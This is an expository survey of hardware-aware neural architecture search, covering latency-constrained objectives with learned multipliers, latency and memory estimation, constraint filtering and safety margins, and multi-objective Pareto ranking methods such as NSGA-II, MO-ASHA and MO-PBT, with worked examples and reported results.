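The gradient-based losses in ProxylessNAS and FBNet don't include a latency target, so the designer has to reach one by trial and error. In *You Only Search Once*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested how hard this is by running FBNet's search with a range of fixed weights on the latency. They used the Jetson AGX Xavier, an Nvidia board for embedded devices. A weight of 0.001 gave a 24 ms network, but 26 ms required a weight between 0.00075 and 0.001. With weights above 0.25, every searchable layer in the resulting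 networks was a skip. They estimated that reaching a required latency takes about ten searches.

Increasing the weight on the penalty also may not give a faster design. Hong, Choi and colleagues (2023) found this in *Enabling Hard Constraints in Differentiable Neural Network and Accelerator Co-Exploration*, where they searched for a network together with the design of a chip to run it, running three searches at each of several weights. They then required at least 60 images per second and automated the trial and error, doubling the weight until the design met the requirement and reducing it if the design was more than twice as fast as necessary. Four existing approaches needed an average of between 4.9 and 6.8 searches each over 100 trials.

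### Letting the search set the weight

Luo and colleagues' own method, LightNAS, adjusts λ during the search. At each step, gradient descent changes the network to reduce

- classification loss + λ × (LAT / T − 1)

where LAT is the predicted latency and T the target. The program then updates λ, using a small step size η:

- new λ = old λ + η × (LAT / T − 1)

The bracket is positive when latency is above T and negative when it is below, so λ rises while the network is too slow and falls while it is too fast.

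This is Lagrange's method for minimizing a loss subject to LAT = T, with λ as the multiplier. The bracket is the derivative of the objective with respect to λ, so the search uses gradient descent on the architecture and gradient ascent on λ. λ can stop changing only when LAT equals T. If the architecture has also settled, a slight increase in latency must reduce the classification loss by as much as it adds to the penalty. The final λ is therefore the slope of the trade-off curve at the target. MnasFPN had to estimate such a slope from trial runs before setting its exponent, whereas LightNAS finds it during the search.

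As an invented example of the updates, suppose T is 24 ms, η is 0.8, and for any λ the search settles on a network that takes 36 − 40λ ms.

| Update | λ before | Latency | LAT / T − 1 | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 36.0 ms | +0.500 | +0.400 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 20.0 ms | −0.167 | −0.133 |
| 3 | 0.267 | 25.3 ms | +0.056 | +0.044 |
| 4 | 0.311 | 23.6 ms | −0.019 | −0.015 |

After the fourth update, λ is 0.296 and the latency is 24.1 ms. Further updates bring λ towards 0.3, where the latency is exactly 24 ms. LightNAS also starts at λ = 0, but its η is only 0.0005, so a network 50 percent over the target raises λ by 0.00025 per update. The architecture shifts a little between updates instead of settling each time.

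On the Xavier board, six searches gave these results:

| Target | Latency | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 20.0 ms | 75.0% |
| 22 ms | 22.1 ms | 75.2% |
| 24 ms | 23.9 ms | 75.5% |
| 26 ms | 26.1 ms | 75.9% |
| 28 ms | 28.2 ms | 76.1% |
| 30 ms | 30.1 ms | 76.4% |

Each search took 10 GPU hours. At about 24 ms, the LightNAS network was 0.9 points more accurate than one that Luo and colleagues found with FBNet's method on the same board. They say their networks strictly satisfy the latency limits, but four of the six exceed them by up to 0.2 ms. The update rule moves latency toward T from either side, so a designer with an absolute ceiling should set T slightly below it. Changing a network after the search can also push it over the limit. Adding squeeze-and-excitation modules to the finished networks raised the latency of the one designed for 28 ms to 30.3 ms.

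Like the absolute reward, this method discourages needless speed. Huai, Kong and colleagues (2023) give the same reason in *On Hardware-Aware Design and Optimization of Edge Intelligence*, that a network faster than necessary may have lost accuracy unnecessarily. The published rule allows λ to become negative, which makes the objective reward extra latency. For a true upper limit, the standard method keeps λ at zero or above so that a fast network incurs no penalty.

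Luo and Liu (2025), in *Exploring Deep-to-Shallow Transformable Neural Networks for Intelligent Embedded Systems*, used the rule again to search for networks whose layers can be merged after training to make the networks faster. Three variants of the search each returned a network that took 20.0 ms on the Xavier. Luo and Liu also ran three searches for each of several targets between 20 and 25 ms, and the latencies were consistently close to the target.

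*Position* (2025) reports the same difference between fixed and learned weights in a simpler problem, where a two-class classifier must give one class an average probability of at least 70 percent. Every fixed penalty in the sweep either left the average below 70 percent or pushed it above and lost accuracy. A learned multiplier brought the average to 70 percent for a wide range of step sizes.

### Searches that do not settle

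A learned multiplier does not guarantee convergence. In the example above, a step size of 1.2 would make λ alternate forever between 0 and 0.6, and the latency between 36 and 12 ms, but a smaller step size would prevent this.

Gaps in the front are harder to deal with. The three bird classifiers from the opening example had 78 percent accuracy at 100 ms, 73 at 60, and 70 at 20. If the target is 60 ms, the large network scores highest while λ is small. It is too slow, so λ rises until the small network scores highest. That one is too fast, so λ falls until the large network scores highest again. The medium network meets the target exactly but is never selected, because the objective for any given λ is a weighted sum, and one of the other two networks always scores higher on it. A search that uses the absolute reward can select the medium network. At β = −0.1, the large and small networks each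 lose 6.7 points, which leaves them with 71.3 and 63.3 against the medium network's 73.

Hu, Wu and He (2020) had a related problem with *TF-NAS*. They aimed for 15 ms on a GPU but got networks at 14.32 and 15.76 ms. They attribute this to the search space, where each layer has only a few possible widths and therefore only a few possible latencies. To fix it, they scale the widths during the search, using the largest factor that keeps the whole network within the target. They then repeat this on the later layers, with fewer layers each time, to use up the remaining latency. Bender and colleagues had considered rescaling the finished network, but they still had to tune β first to get close enough to the target.

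A strong latency penalty can also make the search collapse onto trivial networks. In *LC-NAS* (2020), a search for networks that process 3D point clouds, a latency penalty without a target produced designs with only skips and the smallest filters. Accuracy was reasonable only when the penalty's weight was 0.001 or less. *LC-NAS* instead penalizes only latency above a target. Luo and Liu report a more extreme case on a benchmark with ten image categories. A search using FBNet's table of operation times chose a network with a latency of 0.01 ms and an accuracy of 10 percent, no better than guessing. They attribute this to inaccurate latency estimates.

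Noisy measurements are another difficulty because λ responds to every error in them. *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (2025) compares a fixed multiplier with one that adapts to how many candidates meet the constraints. On two test problems outside architecture search, the fixed multiplier did as well or better, apparently because early estimates of the violations were unreliable. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead minimizes latency, for a group of cooperating AI agents, and uses a multiplier to enforce a minimum accuracy. Latency fell steadily, but accuracy kept oscillating around the required minimum, so a run that stops at an arbitrary step may end below it.

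Hong and colleagues enforce the limit without a learned multiplier. While a design is too slow, their program checks whether the next gradient step would reduce latency. If it wouldn't, the program adds the smallest correction that makes the step reduce latency, and it increases the required reduction by 1 percent each time the design still misses the limit. This method needed one search and 2 GPU hours to reach 60 images per second, compared with 9 to 12 hours for the alternatives. Its networks had an error rate of 4.65 percent, and the alternatives' had at least 5.32 percent. *HardCoRe-NAS* (2021) also treats the maximum latency as a hard constraint in a differentiable search.

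These methods control an estimate of latency, which may differ from the actual latency on the device. *Searching on a Budget* (2025) found that, in nine out of ten runs, networks from one predictor-guided search were slower on an iPhone 13 mini than predicted.

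## Measuring, predicting and filtering by hardware cost

A search may score thousands of candidate networks and needs a hardware cost for each. Timing every network on the phone or chip that will run it gives the most direct figure, but this requires having the device and converting each candidate to run on it. Most searches use an estimate that takes less work to obtain.

### Counts, tables, predictors and timings

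The easiest estimate to compute is a count of multiply-adds, the basic arithmetic steps, which a program can work out from the layer sizes without running the network. This count can be a poor guide to speed. Tan reports that the original MobileNet uses 575 million multiply-adds per image and NASNet uses 564 million, but on a Pixel 1 phone MobileNet takes 113 ms and NASNet takes 183 ms.

Other measurements by the MnasNet team help to show when a count is reliable. The last column below divides latency by the count.

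| Network | Multiply-adds | Latency | Time per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | 575 million | 113 ms | 19.7 ms |
| NASNet-A | 564 million | 183 ms | 32.4 ms |
| AmoebaNet-A | 555 million | 190 ms | 34.2 ms |
| MobileNetV2 | 300 million | 75 ms | 25.0 ms |
| MobileNetV2, widened | 585 million | 143 ms | 24.4 ms |
| MnasNet-A1 | 312 million | 78 ms | 25.0 ms |
| MnasNet-A3 | 403 million | 103 ms | 25.6 ms |

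The number of multiply-adds predicts latency well within a family of networks built from similar layers, but not between families. Both versions of MobileNetV2 and both MnasNets have similar layers, and all four take about 25 ms per 100 million multiply-adds. NASNet and AmoebaNet, whose cells have many small branches, take at least 65 percent longer per multiply-add than MobileNetV1.

One reason is that a chip has to move data as well as compute. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs*, estimate latency with the roofline model, which takes the slower of the two:

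- time = the larger of (operations / operations per second) and (bytes moved / bytes per second)

Suppose a chip can do 10 trillion operations and move 100 gigabytes per second. To produce one token (a word or part of one), a language model with 500 million weights, at two bytes each, does about 1 billion operations and reads 1 gigabyte of weights. The arithmetic takes 0.1 ms and the reading takes 10 ms. Halving the operations would save no time unless it also reduced the bytes read.

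Sun and colleagues used this model to search for language models that meet latency and memory limits on the Jetson Orin, an Nvidia board for robots and vehicles. They benchmarked 1,942 designs on the board and trained 170 of them on 10 billion tokens each. They used the trained models to fit a formula that predicts a design's loss from its depth, width and other dimensions. With one formula for loss and another for latency, they could compare designs without training or running them. Their chosen design matched the latency of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing small model, and had 19.4 percent lower perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text).

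The lookup tables in ProxylessNAS, FBNet and TuNAS contain measured timings of individual operations, so adding them up leaves out effects between layers. For instance, the device's software may merge two neighbouring operations into one, so that the network runs in less time than the sum. A learned predictor can capture such effects because it is a statistical model fitted to timings of a sample of whole networks. It estimates latency from a network's design, and is likely to be less accurate for designs unlike those in the sample.

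Counting works better for memory. Nvidia used a search with a memory limit to design *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt*, a language model for devices with 24 gigabytes of memory. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes how the team converted the limit into a target number of weights before the search began, allowing for the precision of the stored weights and the model's working memory. At 2 bits each, the 74 billion weights of the final model would take 18.5 gigabytes. Memory estimates can still be too low. The formula that Brandimarte and colleagues use for small devices adds the weights to the largest output of any single layer, but a device may have to hold a layer's input and output at the same time. A network that fits by this formula could therefore be too large for the device.

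### Admitting only what fits

The simplest way to enforce a hard constraint on hardware cost is to estimate each candidate's cost and reject any over the limit before training. This suits memory particularly well, because a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of working memory can't run a network that needs 600, however accurate it is.

Garavagno, Ragusa and colleagues (2025), in *Searching Neural Architectures for Sensor Nodes on IoT Gateways*, reject networks that exceed resource limits, using a search space small enough to list in full. Each network is described by its width and its number of blocks. Starting from the narrowest network, the program adds blocks until the design exceeds the sensor's working memory, its storage or a maximum number of multiply-adds. It then increases the width and starts again, stopping when even a network with no added blocks exceeds a limit.

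The search also runs on a small computer, so that private data never leaves the building. The team therefore limits the time and energy of the search as well. The program times the training of the largest allowed network, works out how many networks of that size it could train within those limits, and keeps that many from the start of its list. Because the list begins with the narrowest networks, a short search never tries the wide ones, even if they would fit on the sensor. On a task of detecting people in images, a search on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2 took under 10 hours, compared with four days for the team's previous method.

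To search a larger space, Once-for-All (2020) trains one supernet and then looks within it for the best smaller network that meets the latency limit. An evolutionary search of this kind admits only subnetworks within the limit to its population and replaces any offspring that exceed it. The compute-intensive training happens once, so fitting the network to another phone requires only new latency data and another search. MCUNet, also from 2020, applies hardware-aware search to microcontrollers with only kilobytes of memory. It designs the network together with the software that runs it, because that software's memory use affects how large the network can be.

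*Nemotron-Flash* (2025) describes a similar evolutionary search for small language models, without a supernet. The program trains each candidate briefly, records its perplexity, and looks up its latency in a table. It removes the oldest candidates as it adds new ones, and finally returns the candidate with the lowest perplexity that meets the latency limit. The brief training only has to rank the candidates correctly, because the team trains the chosen design properly afterwards.

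### Choosing blocks with a solver

For large language models, even brief training of each candidate takes too much compute. *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by training parts instead of whole models. It started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a trained model with 80 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The search had 6 options for every attention part and 9 for every feed-forward part, including leaving the part out. That gives 54 combinations per layer and about 10^138 possible models.

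The method has five steps:

1. Train each alternative part on its own to reproduce the output of the part it would replace.
2. Time it on the target GPU with various input lengths and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), and record its memory use.
3. Put it into the original model, with everything else unchanged, and measure how far the model's predictions shift.
4. Have a solver choose one combination for each layer. It minimizes the sum of the shifts, subject to a maximum memory, a maximum latency and a minimum throughput, which is the number of tokens processed per second.
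5. Train the assembled model to imitate the original.

A three-layer example with invented numbers shows what the solver does. Damage here stands for the shift in predictions.

| Layer | Full width | Half width | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 ms, damage 0 | 3 ms, damage 1 | 0 ms, damage 9 |
| 2 | 5 ms, damage 0 | 3 ms, damage 2 | 0 ms, damage 4 |
| 3 | 5 ms, damage 0 | 3 ms, damage 4 | 0 ms, damage 10 |

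The full model takes 15 ms. With a 10 ms limit, the best choice is to remove layer 2, which causes a damage of 4. With an 11 ms limit, it is better to keep all three layers and halve the first two, which causes a damage of 3. At Puzzle's scale, a solver still needs only seconds, so the team can try many limits with one set of trained parts.

The resulting model, Nemotron-51B, fits on a single H100 GPU. Across six workloads its throughput per GPU was 1.76 to 2.17 times that of the original, and it kept 98.4 percent of the original's accuracy on average, but only 93.4 percent on a summarization test. Its performance also degraded on inputs longer than 64,000 tokens; the final training used 8,000 tokens.

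The choice of score in step 3 also matters. In a separate experiment on a smaller Llama model, Bercovich and colleagues scored parts by their effect on half the subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The resulting model scored 66.2 percent on the other half, compared with 64.9 percent for a model chosen by the general shift in predictions. But it did worse in conversation, scoring 7.57 out of 10 compared with 8.06. The two models had almost the same throughput, so the hardware limit did not prevent the loss in quality from using a narrow score.

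A successor from July 2026 gives a clear case of a stated target, a measured result and a loss of accuracy. Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, compressed Nemotron-3-Super, a model with 120.7 billion weights, to 75.3 billion. Their stated aim was to double the throughput of a server with eight B200 GPUs while each user received at least 100 tokens per second. Elsewhere they give the design target as 1.6 times. They measured two workloads:

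| Workload | Original | Compressed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 tokens in, 2,000 out | 5,128 tokens/s | 8,210 tokens/s | 1.60 |
| 8,000 tokens in, 64,000 out | 20,939 tokens/s | 42,601 tokens/s | 2.03 |

The compressed model meets the lower target on both workloads, but it meets the higher one only when its output is much longer than its input. After extensive retraining, its average accuracy across the benchmarks was 70.7 percent, down from 71.9 percent.

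This search also scored the parts more than once, because adding up the damage from single replacements ignores interactions between them. For example, narrowing one layer may make a later one more important. The team therefore compressed the model in three rounds, retraining it after each round and then scoring the parts again in the retrained model. Three rounds averaged 69.05 across ten benchmarks, against 68.48 for a single round.

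Their measurements also show that token throughput can overstate how much faster a model completes requests. The smaller Nemotron-3-Nano produces 5.84 times as many tokens per second as Super on the same server, but completes only 3.87 times as many requests per minute because its answers are longer.

### What a safety margin costs

All these filters compare an estimate with a limit, and errors matter most for candidates close to the limit. Suppose the limit is 50 ms and a search proposes 1,000 networks whose true latencies are spread evenly between 40 and 60 ms. The predictor's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 ms. The search either admits every network with a predicted latency of at most 50 ms or lowers that cutoff by a safety margin.

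| Margin | Admitted | Admitted but over 50 ms | Within 50 ms but rejected | Over 50 ms among those in the top 1 ms admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 500 | 40 (8%) | 40 | 40% |
| 2 ms | 400 | 8 (2%) | 108 | 11% |
| 4 ms | 300 | 1 (0.3%) | 201 | 1% |

With no margin, 8 percent of the admitted networks break the limit, but the risk is probably higher for the network the search selects. The search picks the most accurate network, and slower networks are usually more accurate, so its predicted latency will probably be close to 50 ms. Among networks predicted at 49 to 50 ms, 40 percent are too slow. A margin of 4 ms almost removes the problem, but it rejects 201 of the 500 networks that would have met the limit. By the MnasNet team's rule of thumb, moving from 50 to 46 ms also lowers the accuracy of a network at 75 percent by about 0.4 points.

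It is often better to time the best few networks on the device before choosing one, since timing a finished network is much quicker than training it. These timings also show whether the predictions have a consistent error. If every network runs 3 ms slower than predicted, the team can add 3 ms to each prediction.

### Margins with a stated coverage rate

A team that doesn't know the size of its predictor's errors can set the margin from measurements. For example, it might time 100 networks and find that 90 percent of them run at most 2.6 ms slower than predicted. If it sets the margin to 2.6 ms, about 90 percent of new networks should also stay within it. This is the basic form of conformal prediction, and the 90 percent is called its coverage. The guarantee assumes that new candidates resemble the first 100, but a search violates this assumption as it learns to propose different networks.

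In October 2026, Brandimarte and colleagues studied how to avoid training candidates that are unlikely to do well. A small neural network predicts each candidate's reward, which combines accuracy with penalties for latency and memory. The program adds a margin to this predicted reward, not to a latency limit, to get an optimistic bound. If the bound is below a chosen threshold, the program discards the candidate without training it. It always trains the first 100 candidates to set the initial margin.

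The main version adjusts the margin after every candidate it trains. For a coverage of 90 percent, the margin rises by 0.045 whenever the true reward exceeds the bound and falls by 0.005 whenever it doesn't. Nine falls cancel one rise, so in the long run the bound fails about one time in ten, whatever the search proposes. The team compared this with a margin fixed after the first 100 candidates, and with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty. On a family of image classifiers, the coverage was:

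| Requested coverage | Adaptive margin | Fixed margin | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.9% | 92.3% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 81.3% | 99.4% |
| 80% | 79.8% | 83.9% | 99.0% |
| 70% | 70.1% | 78.9% | 99.0% |

The fixed margin's coverage also varied between runs, from 61 to 98 percent when 80 percent was requested. Across three families of networks, searches with the adaptive filter discarded 25 to 50 percent of candidates at the chosen thresholds and still found the same best network as a search without a filter. In one of the families, a filter that recalculated its margin after every 50 trained candidates discarded the best network before it was trained, and the search ended with 48.1 percent accuracy instead of 50.5.

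The adaptive filter had accurate coverage, but the Gaussian process performed better when the team replayed the filters on a search in which every candidate had been trained, so that the rewards of discarded candidates were known. At a requested coverage of 95 percent, the adaptive filter discarded 26 percent of candidates, and 6.6 percent of the discarded candidates had rewards above the threshold. The Gaussian process discarded 53 percent and lost no good candidates, although its coverage was well above the requested rate. The adaptive filter's coverage was also accurate only on average. In a search that builds networks layer by layer, with a requested coverage of 90 percent, it covered only 60 to 75 percent of partial networks with 14 to 20 layers.

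The most serious failure came from short training. The experiment used a public table of 15,625 small networks that lists each one's accuracy after 12 and after 200 epochs. A network counted as good if its reward after 200 epochs was at least 0.438, the median. The search used only the 12-epoch rewards, which were 0.21 lower on average, so 99 percent of the good networks were below the threshold after 12 epochs. Filters that kept the threshold at 0.438 wrongly discarded between 83 and 99 percent of the good networks. Coverage could not prevent this because it measures how well the bound fits the 12-epoch rewards.

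Lowering the threshold to 0.214, the median after 12 epochs, solved the problem but saved little training. At intermediate thresholds, filters that discarded 40 percent of candidates lost roughly 30 to 40 percent of the good ones. The filters performed similarly, so the threshold mattered more than the method for setting the margin.

### Searching at the wrong precision

A network's accuracy on the device can differ from the accuracy measured during the search, even when the hardware cost estimate is correct. Training usually stores each number in 32 bits, but many small chips calculate with 16 or fewer. Rounding to fewer bits can reduce accuracy, as it did when Din and colleagues converted networks written by a language model to run on a tablet.

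Thind, Katturu and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Aligned Low-Precision Neural Architecture Search for Spaceborne Edge AI*, measured this loss in a search for networks that mark ships in satellite images. The networks were meant to run on the Myriad X, a low-power Intel chip that works in 16 bits. An evolutionary algorithm ran for 10 generations of 16 networks each. Its fitness score combined a network's speed on the chip with its mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes.

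The team trained each candidate for 10 epochs at 32 bits, then converted it and ran it on the chip. In the new version of the search, it added 10 epochs of fine-tuning in which the program rounded weights and layer outputs to 16 bits, as the chip would, and it took the fitness from the chip's results after that. For one network with 95,791 weights, the results were:

| Training | Where it ran | mIoU |
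|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | GPU | 0.85 |
| 32 bits, then converted | Myriad X | 0.78 |
| 32 bits, then fine-tuned with 16-bit rounding | Myriad X | 0.826 |

Fine-tuning recovered about two thirds of the loss without adding any weights. All three figures come from the same architecture, so the gain came from fine-tuning for the chip's precision, not from choosing a different network. Thind and colleagues also report that more of the population did well on the chip in the new search. But the fine-tuned networks were trained for 20 epochs and the others for 10, and no network was trained for 10 more epochs at 32 bits for comparison, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training. The case for measuring accuracy on the chip is stronger, since the GPU score overstated the converted network's mIoU by 0.07.

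### When the proposals cover only part of the range

A filter can choose only among the networks that a search proposes. In *LLM-NAS*, Zhu, Zhang and Huang (2025) asked a language model, GPT-4.1, to design image classifiers for particular devices. Given a plain description of the task, it kept proposing similar networks within a small part of the latency range. They then asked for a variety of latencies and gave the model the previous round's accuracy and latency. The proposals became faster overall but still left gaps, with few good designs at low latency to meet a tight limit.

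The solution divides the search space into six groups by the number of 3×3 convolutions, a type of layer with many weights. One group contains networks with none, and another contains those with four or more. The language model must work within each group separately, altering and combining the best designs found there so far. It also keeps a list of design rules, which it revises after each round. At the end, the program merges the results and keeps the designs that no other design dominates. The convolution count is crude, but it only has to spread the proposals out, and the latencies come from a table of measurements on six real devices.

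On an image task with 100 categories, the full method reached an average hypervolume of 0.978 across the devices. The average fell to 0.516 without the groups, and to 0.843 when Zhu and colleagues kept the groups but replaced the language model with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. The grouping therefore contributed much more than the language model did.

The broader coverage included very fast networks. On a ten-category task, the fastest design for a small Nvidia GPU ran in 1.78 ms with 89.2 percent accuracy, while the fastest from a competing method ran in 2.30 ms with 92.3 percent. The search took about three minutes, compared with days for methods that train a supernet. This excludes the time needed to measure the latencies in the table and train the accuracy predictor, which a team with a new device or search space would have to do first.

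## Pareto ranking and multi-objective population-based training

The LLM-NAS search used dominance at the end to merge its six groups of designs. Other searches use dominance in every round to decide which candidates survive, so they also need a way to rank candidates when neither dominates the other.

### Sorting six networks into fronts

In this hypothetical example, a search has produced six image classifiers. The team wants high accuracy on ordinary images and high robust accuracy, meaning accuracy on images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool the network.

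| Network | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Networks that dominate it | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 10% | none | 1 |
| B | 88% | 34% | none | 1 |
| C | 84% | 36% | none | 1 |
| D | 72% | 50% | none | 1 |
| E | 82% | 30% | B, C | 2 |
| F | 70% | 28% | B, C, D, E | 3 |

Non-dominated sorting first finds the networks that no other network dominates. A, B, C and D form this first front. The program sets them aside and repeats the process with the rest, which puts E in the second front and F in the third. Every network in an earlier front ranks above every network in a later one. Units do not affect the sorting, because it compares accuracy only with accuracy and robustness only with robustness.

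If the search can keep only three networks, it has to drop one from the first front. NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that Deb, Pratap and colleagues introduced in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (2002), breaks such ties by crowding distance. The networks at the two ends of the front, A and D, rank first. For each of the others, the program takes the gap between its two neighbours on each criterion, divides it by the range of the front on that criterion, and adds the results:

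- B: (92 − 84)/20 + (36 − 10)/40 = 1.05
- C: (88 − 72)/20 + (50 − 34)/40 = 1.20

C has more space around it, so the search keeps C and drops B.

Another rule, greedy selection of the most distant point, ranks the most accurate network first and then repeatedly adds the network farthest from its nearest already ranked neighbour. It ranks A first and D second. B is then 22.6 points from its nearest ranked neighbour and C is 18.4, so the search keeps B and drops C. If the program first scaled both criteria to run from 0 to 1, C would come third instead. The choice of units therefore affects the ranking within a front but not the ranking between fronts.

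Crowding distance can keep two nearly identical networks and drop a more distinct one. Suppose a search can keep five of six networks, which lie on a straight front at positions 0, 10, 20, 58, 62 and 100. Crowding distance drops the network at 10, because its neighbours are only 20 apart, and keeps those at 58 and 62, whose neighbours are each 42 apart. Greedy selection drops the network at 62 instead, ranking it last because the one at 58 is only 4 away.

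### Hypervolume

With two criteria, the hypervolume of a front is an area. Each network contributes the rectangle between its own scores and the fixed bad reference point, and overlapping areas count once. With a reference point of 60 percent accuracy and 0 percent robust accuracy, the area for the six networks consists of four slices:

- robust accuracy from 0 to 10, where A reaches furthest: 10 × 32 = 320
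- from 10 to 34, where B does: 24 × 28 = 672
- from 34 to 36, where C does: 2 × 24 = 48
- from 36 to 50, where only D remains: 14 × 12 = 168

The total is 1,208, and E and F contribute nothing to it. Removing one of the other networks lowers the total by 168 for D, 96 for B, 40 for A and 24 for C. Karl and colleagues describe an algorithm, SMS-EMOA, that ranks the networks within a front by these contributions. It would drop C, which contributes the least.

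The result depends on the reference point. If the reference point's accuracy were 70 percent instead of 60, D's contribution would fall from 168 to 28, and D would rank below A. Hypervolumes are therefore comparable only when they are computed with the same reference point.

### Scores that reach a dent in the front

C lies in a concave part of the front between B and D, so no weighted sum can select it, as with the medium bird classifier in the opening example. Adding three quarters of B's scores to one quarter of D's gives the same accuracy as C and 2 points more robust accuracy. Under any weighted sum, this mixture scores no higher than the better of B and D, so one of them beats C whenever robust accuracy has a positive weight.

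The Tchebycheff (or Chebyshev) score, which selected the medium classifier, can select C too, and so can the extended version used in ParEGO, a Bayesian optimization method. If f is the network's value on criterion i, z the best value among the candidates and w the weight, the two scores (lower is better) are:

- Tchebycheff score = the largest of wᵢ × (zᵢ − fᵢ)
- ParEGO score = Tchebycheff score + ρ × the sum of all wᵢ × (zᵢ − fᵢ), with ρ = 0.05

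If each missing point of accuracy counts 1.5 and each missing point of robust accuracy counts 1, the Tchebycheff scores are 14 for C, 16 for B, 30 for D and 40 for A, so C has the lowest score and ranks first. A network with 83 percent accuracy and 36 percent robust accuracy would also score 14, even though C dominates it. ParEGO adds an extra term that breaks such ties, giving C a score of 15.3 and the other network 15.4.

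ParEGO draws new weights in every round, so it targets different parts of the front in different rounds. Karl and colleagues caution that evenly drawn weights don't necessarily produce an evenly spread set of networks.

### MO-ASHA

A score that can reach every point on a front may still guide a search badly. In *Multi-objective Asynchronous Successive Halving*, Schmucker, Donini and colleagues (2021) compared three scalarizations with two forms of Pareto ranking. Their method, MO-ASHA, starts many networks with random settings and trains each briefly. It promotes roughly the best third to a stage with three times as much training, then repeats this at later stages. A free machine starts its next job immediately instead of waiting for the others to finish a stage. The experiments varied only the rule for choosing which networks to promote.

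One task was to find accurate and fast image classifiers in a public table of 15,625 architectures. All three scalarizations concentrated on very fast networks and neglected the slower, more accurate ones. On the hardest of the three image sets, the weighted sum and ParEGO's score did worse than random search. Schmucker and colleagues point to the scales of the criteria, which affect scalarizations strongly and Pareto ranking much less. A concave front can't explain ParEGO's failure, since ParEGO's score can reach concave parts. Pareto ranking with greedy selection had the best front by the end.

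A second task used Adult, a set of US census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The added criterion was the gap between men and women in the rate of positive predictions. The front was concave, and Pareto ranking again gave the best hypervolume. For a more practical comparison, the team looked at the most accurate network each method found with a gap of at most 0.1. The average validation error was between 0.164 and 0.167 for all five versions of MO-ASHA and for random search, so the method with the best overall front did not find a much more accurate network within that limit.

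### Ordinary population-based training

MO-ASHA gives each network fixed settings. In population-based training (PBT), the settings change while the networks train. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, describe this cycle:

1. Every network in the population trains for a while by gradient descent, with its own settings.
2. The program measures each network's fitness.
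3. In the exploit step, a poor network takes over the weights and settings of a better one.
4. In the explore step, the program slightly alters the copied settings.
5. Training continues from the copied weights.

With enough machines, the search takes about as long as training one network. It also finds a schedule, such as a learning rate that falls during training, rather than a single fixed value.

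Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a small problem. Two numbers, a and b, both start at 0.9, and the fitness is 1.2 − (a² + b²). Gradient descent can't use this formula directly, and it shrinks only a under one setting and only b under the other. A run that keeps the same setting throughout can get no higher than 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39, but a run that switches partway can shrink both numbers and approach 1.2. PBT can make this switch because the copy keeps the progress already made.

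Population-based training (PBT) favours settings that improve performance quickly. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that good hand-designed schedules keep the learning rate high for much of training, while PBT's greedy selection can produce worse final networks.

PBT can also tune the weights in a combined loss. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) describes such a search with 12 networks that each learn several tasks. The search adjusts each task's weight during training but compares the networks on a single number, so it pushes them all towards the same compromise between tasks.

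### Ranking the population by dominance

Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Objective Population Based Training*, replaced the single number with Pareto ranking and left the rest of PBT nearly unchanged. Their method, MO-PBT, trains 32 networks for 100 epochs and pauses every 2 epochs to rank them by non-dominated sorting, greedily selecting the most distant point within each front. It then replaces each of the bottom eight networks with a copy of a randomly chosen network from the top eight. Each setting takes its value from a short ordered list. After copying, MO-PBT usually moves the setting up to three places along the list and occasionally draws a new value at random.

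The team tried three kinds of task:

- **Precision and recall:** precision is the share of positive predictions that are right, and recall is the share of true positives that the network finds. The three datasets were Adult, Higgs (particle physics) and Click (advertising).
- **Accuracy and fairness:** the networks predicted income on Adult and an "attractive" label on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities. Unfairness was the gap between men and women in average prediction.
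- **Accuracy and robustness:** the networks classified the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 categories.

In the fairness and robustness tasks, the inner loop also optimized the added criterion. The training loss was the classification loss plus λ times a penalty for unfairness or lack of robustness. λ was one of the hyperparameters that PBT adjusted, so the outer loop chose how heavily to weight the added criterion for each network at each stage of training.

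For comparison, the team ran PBT with one criterion as the fitness, PBT with ParEGO's score under random weights, and PBT with a second scalarization. It also ran random search and MO-ASHA, which had as much time as the slowest PBT run. Each method had 10 runs on the tables of data and 5 on the images. The average hypervolumes on validation data, multiplied by 100, were:

| Task | Random search | PBT, first criterion only | PBT, second criterion only | Better scalarized PBT | MO-ASHA | MO-PBT |
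|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision/recall, Adult | 68.69 | 69.61 | 63.80 | 68.79 | 67.89 | 70.59 |
| Precision/recall, Higgs | 36.88 | 38.14 | 33.40 | 37.40 | 37.46 | 39.22 |
| Precision/recall, Click | 35.22 | 34.65 | 34.33 | 35.01 | 35.69 | 37.39 |
| Accuracy/fairness, CelebA | 16.51 | 16.53 | 15.17 | 16.59 | 16.39 | 16.76 |
| Accuracy/fairness, Adult | 3.64 | 3.69 | 2.80 | 3.55 | 3.74 | 3.81 |
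| Accuracy/robustness, CIFAR-10 | 33.84 | 24.65 | 33.94 | 34.74 | 33.62 | 35.40 |
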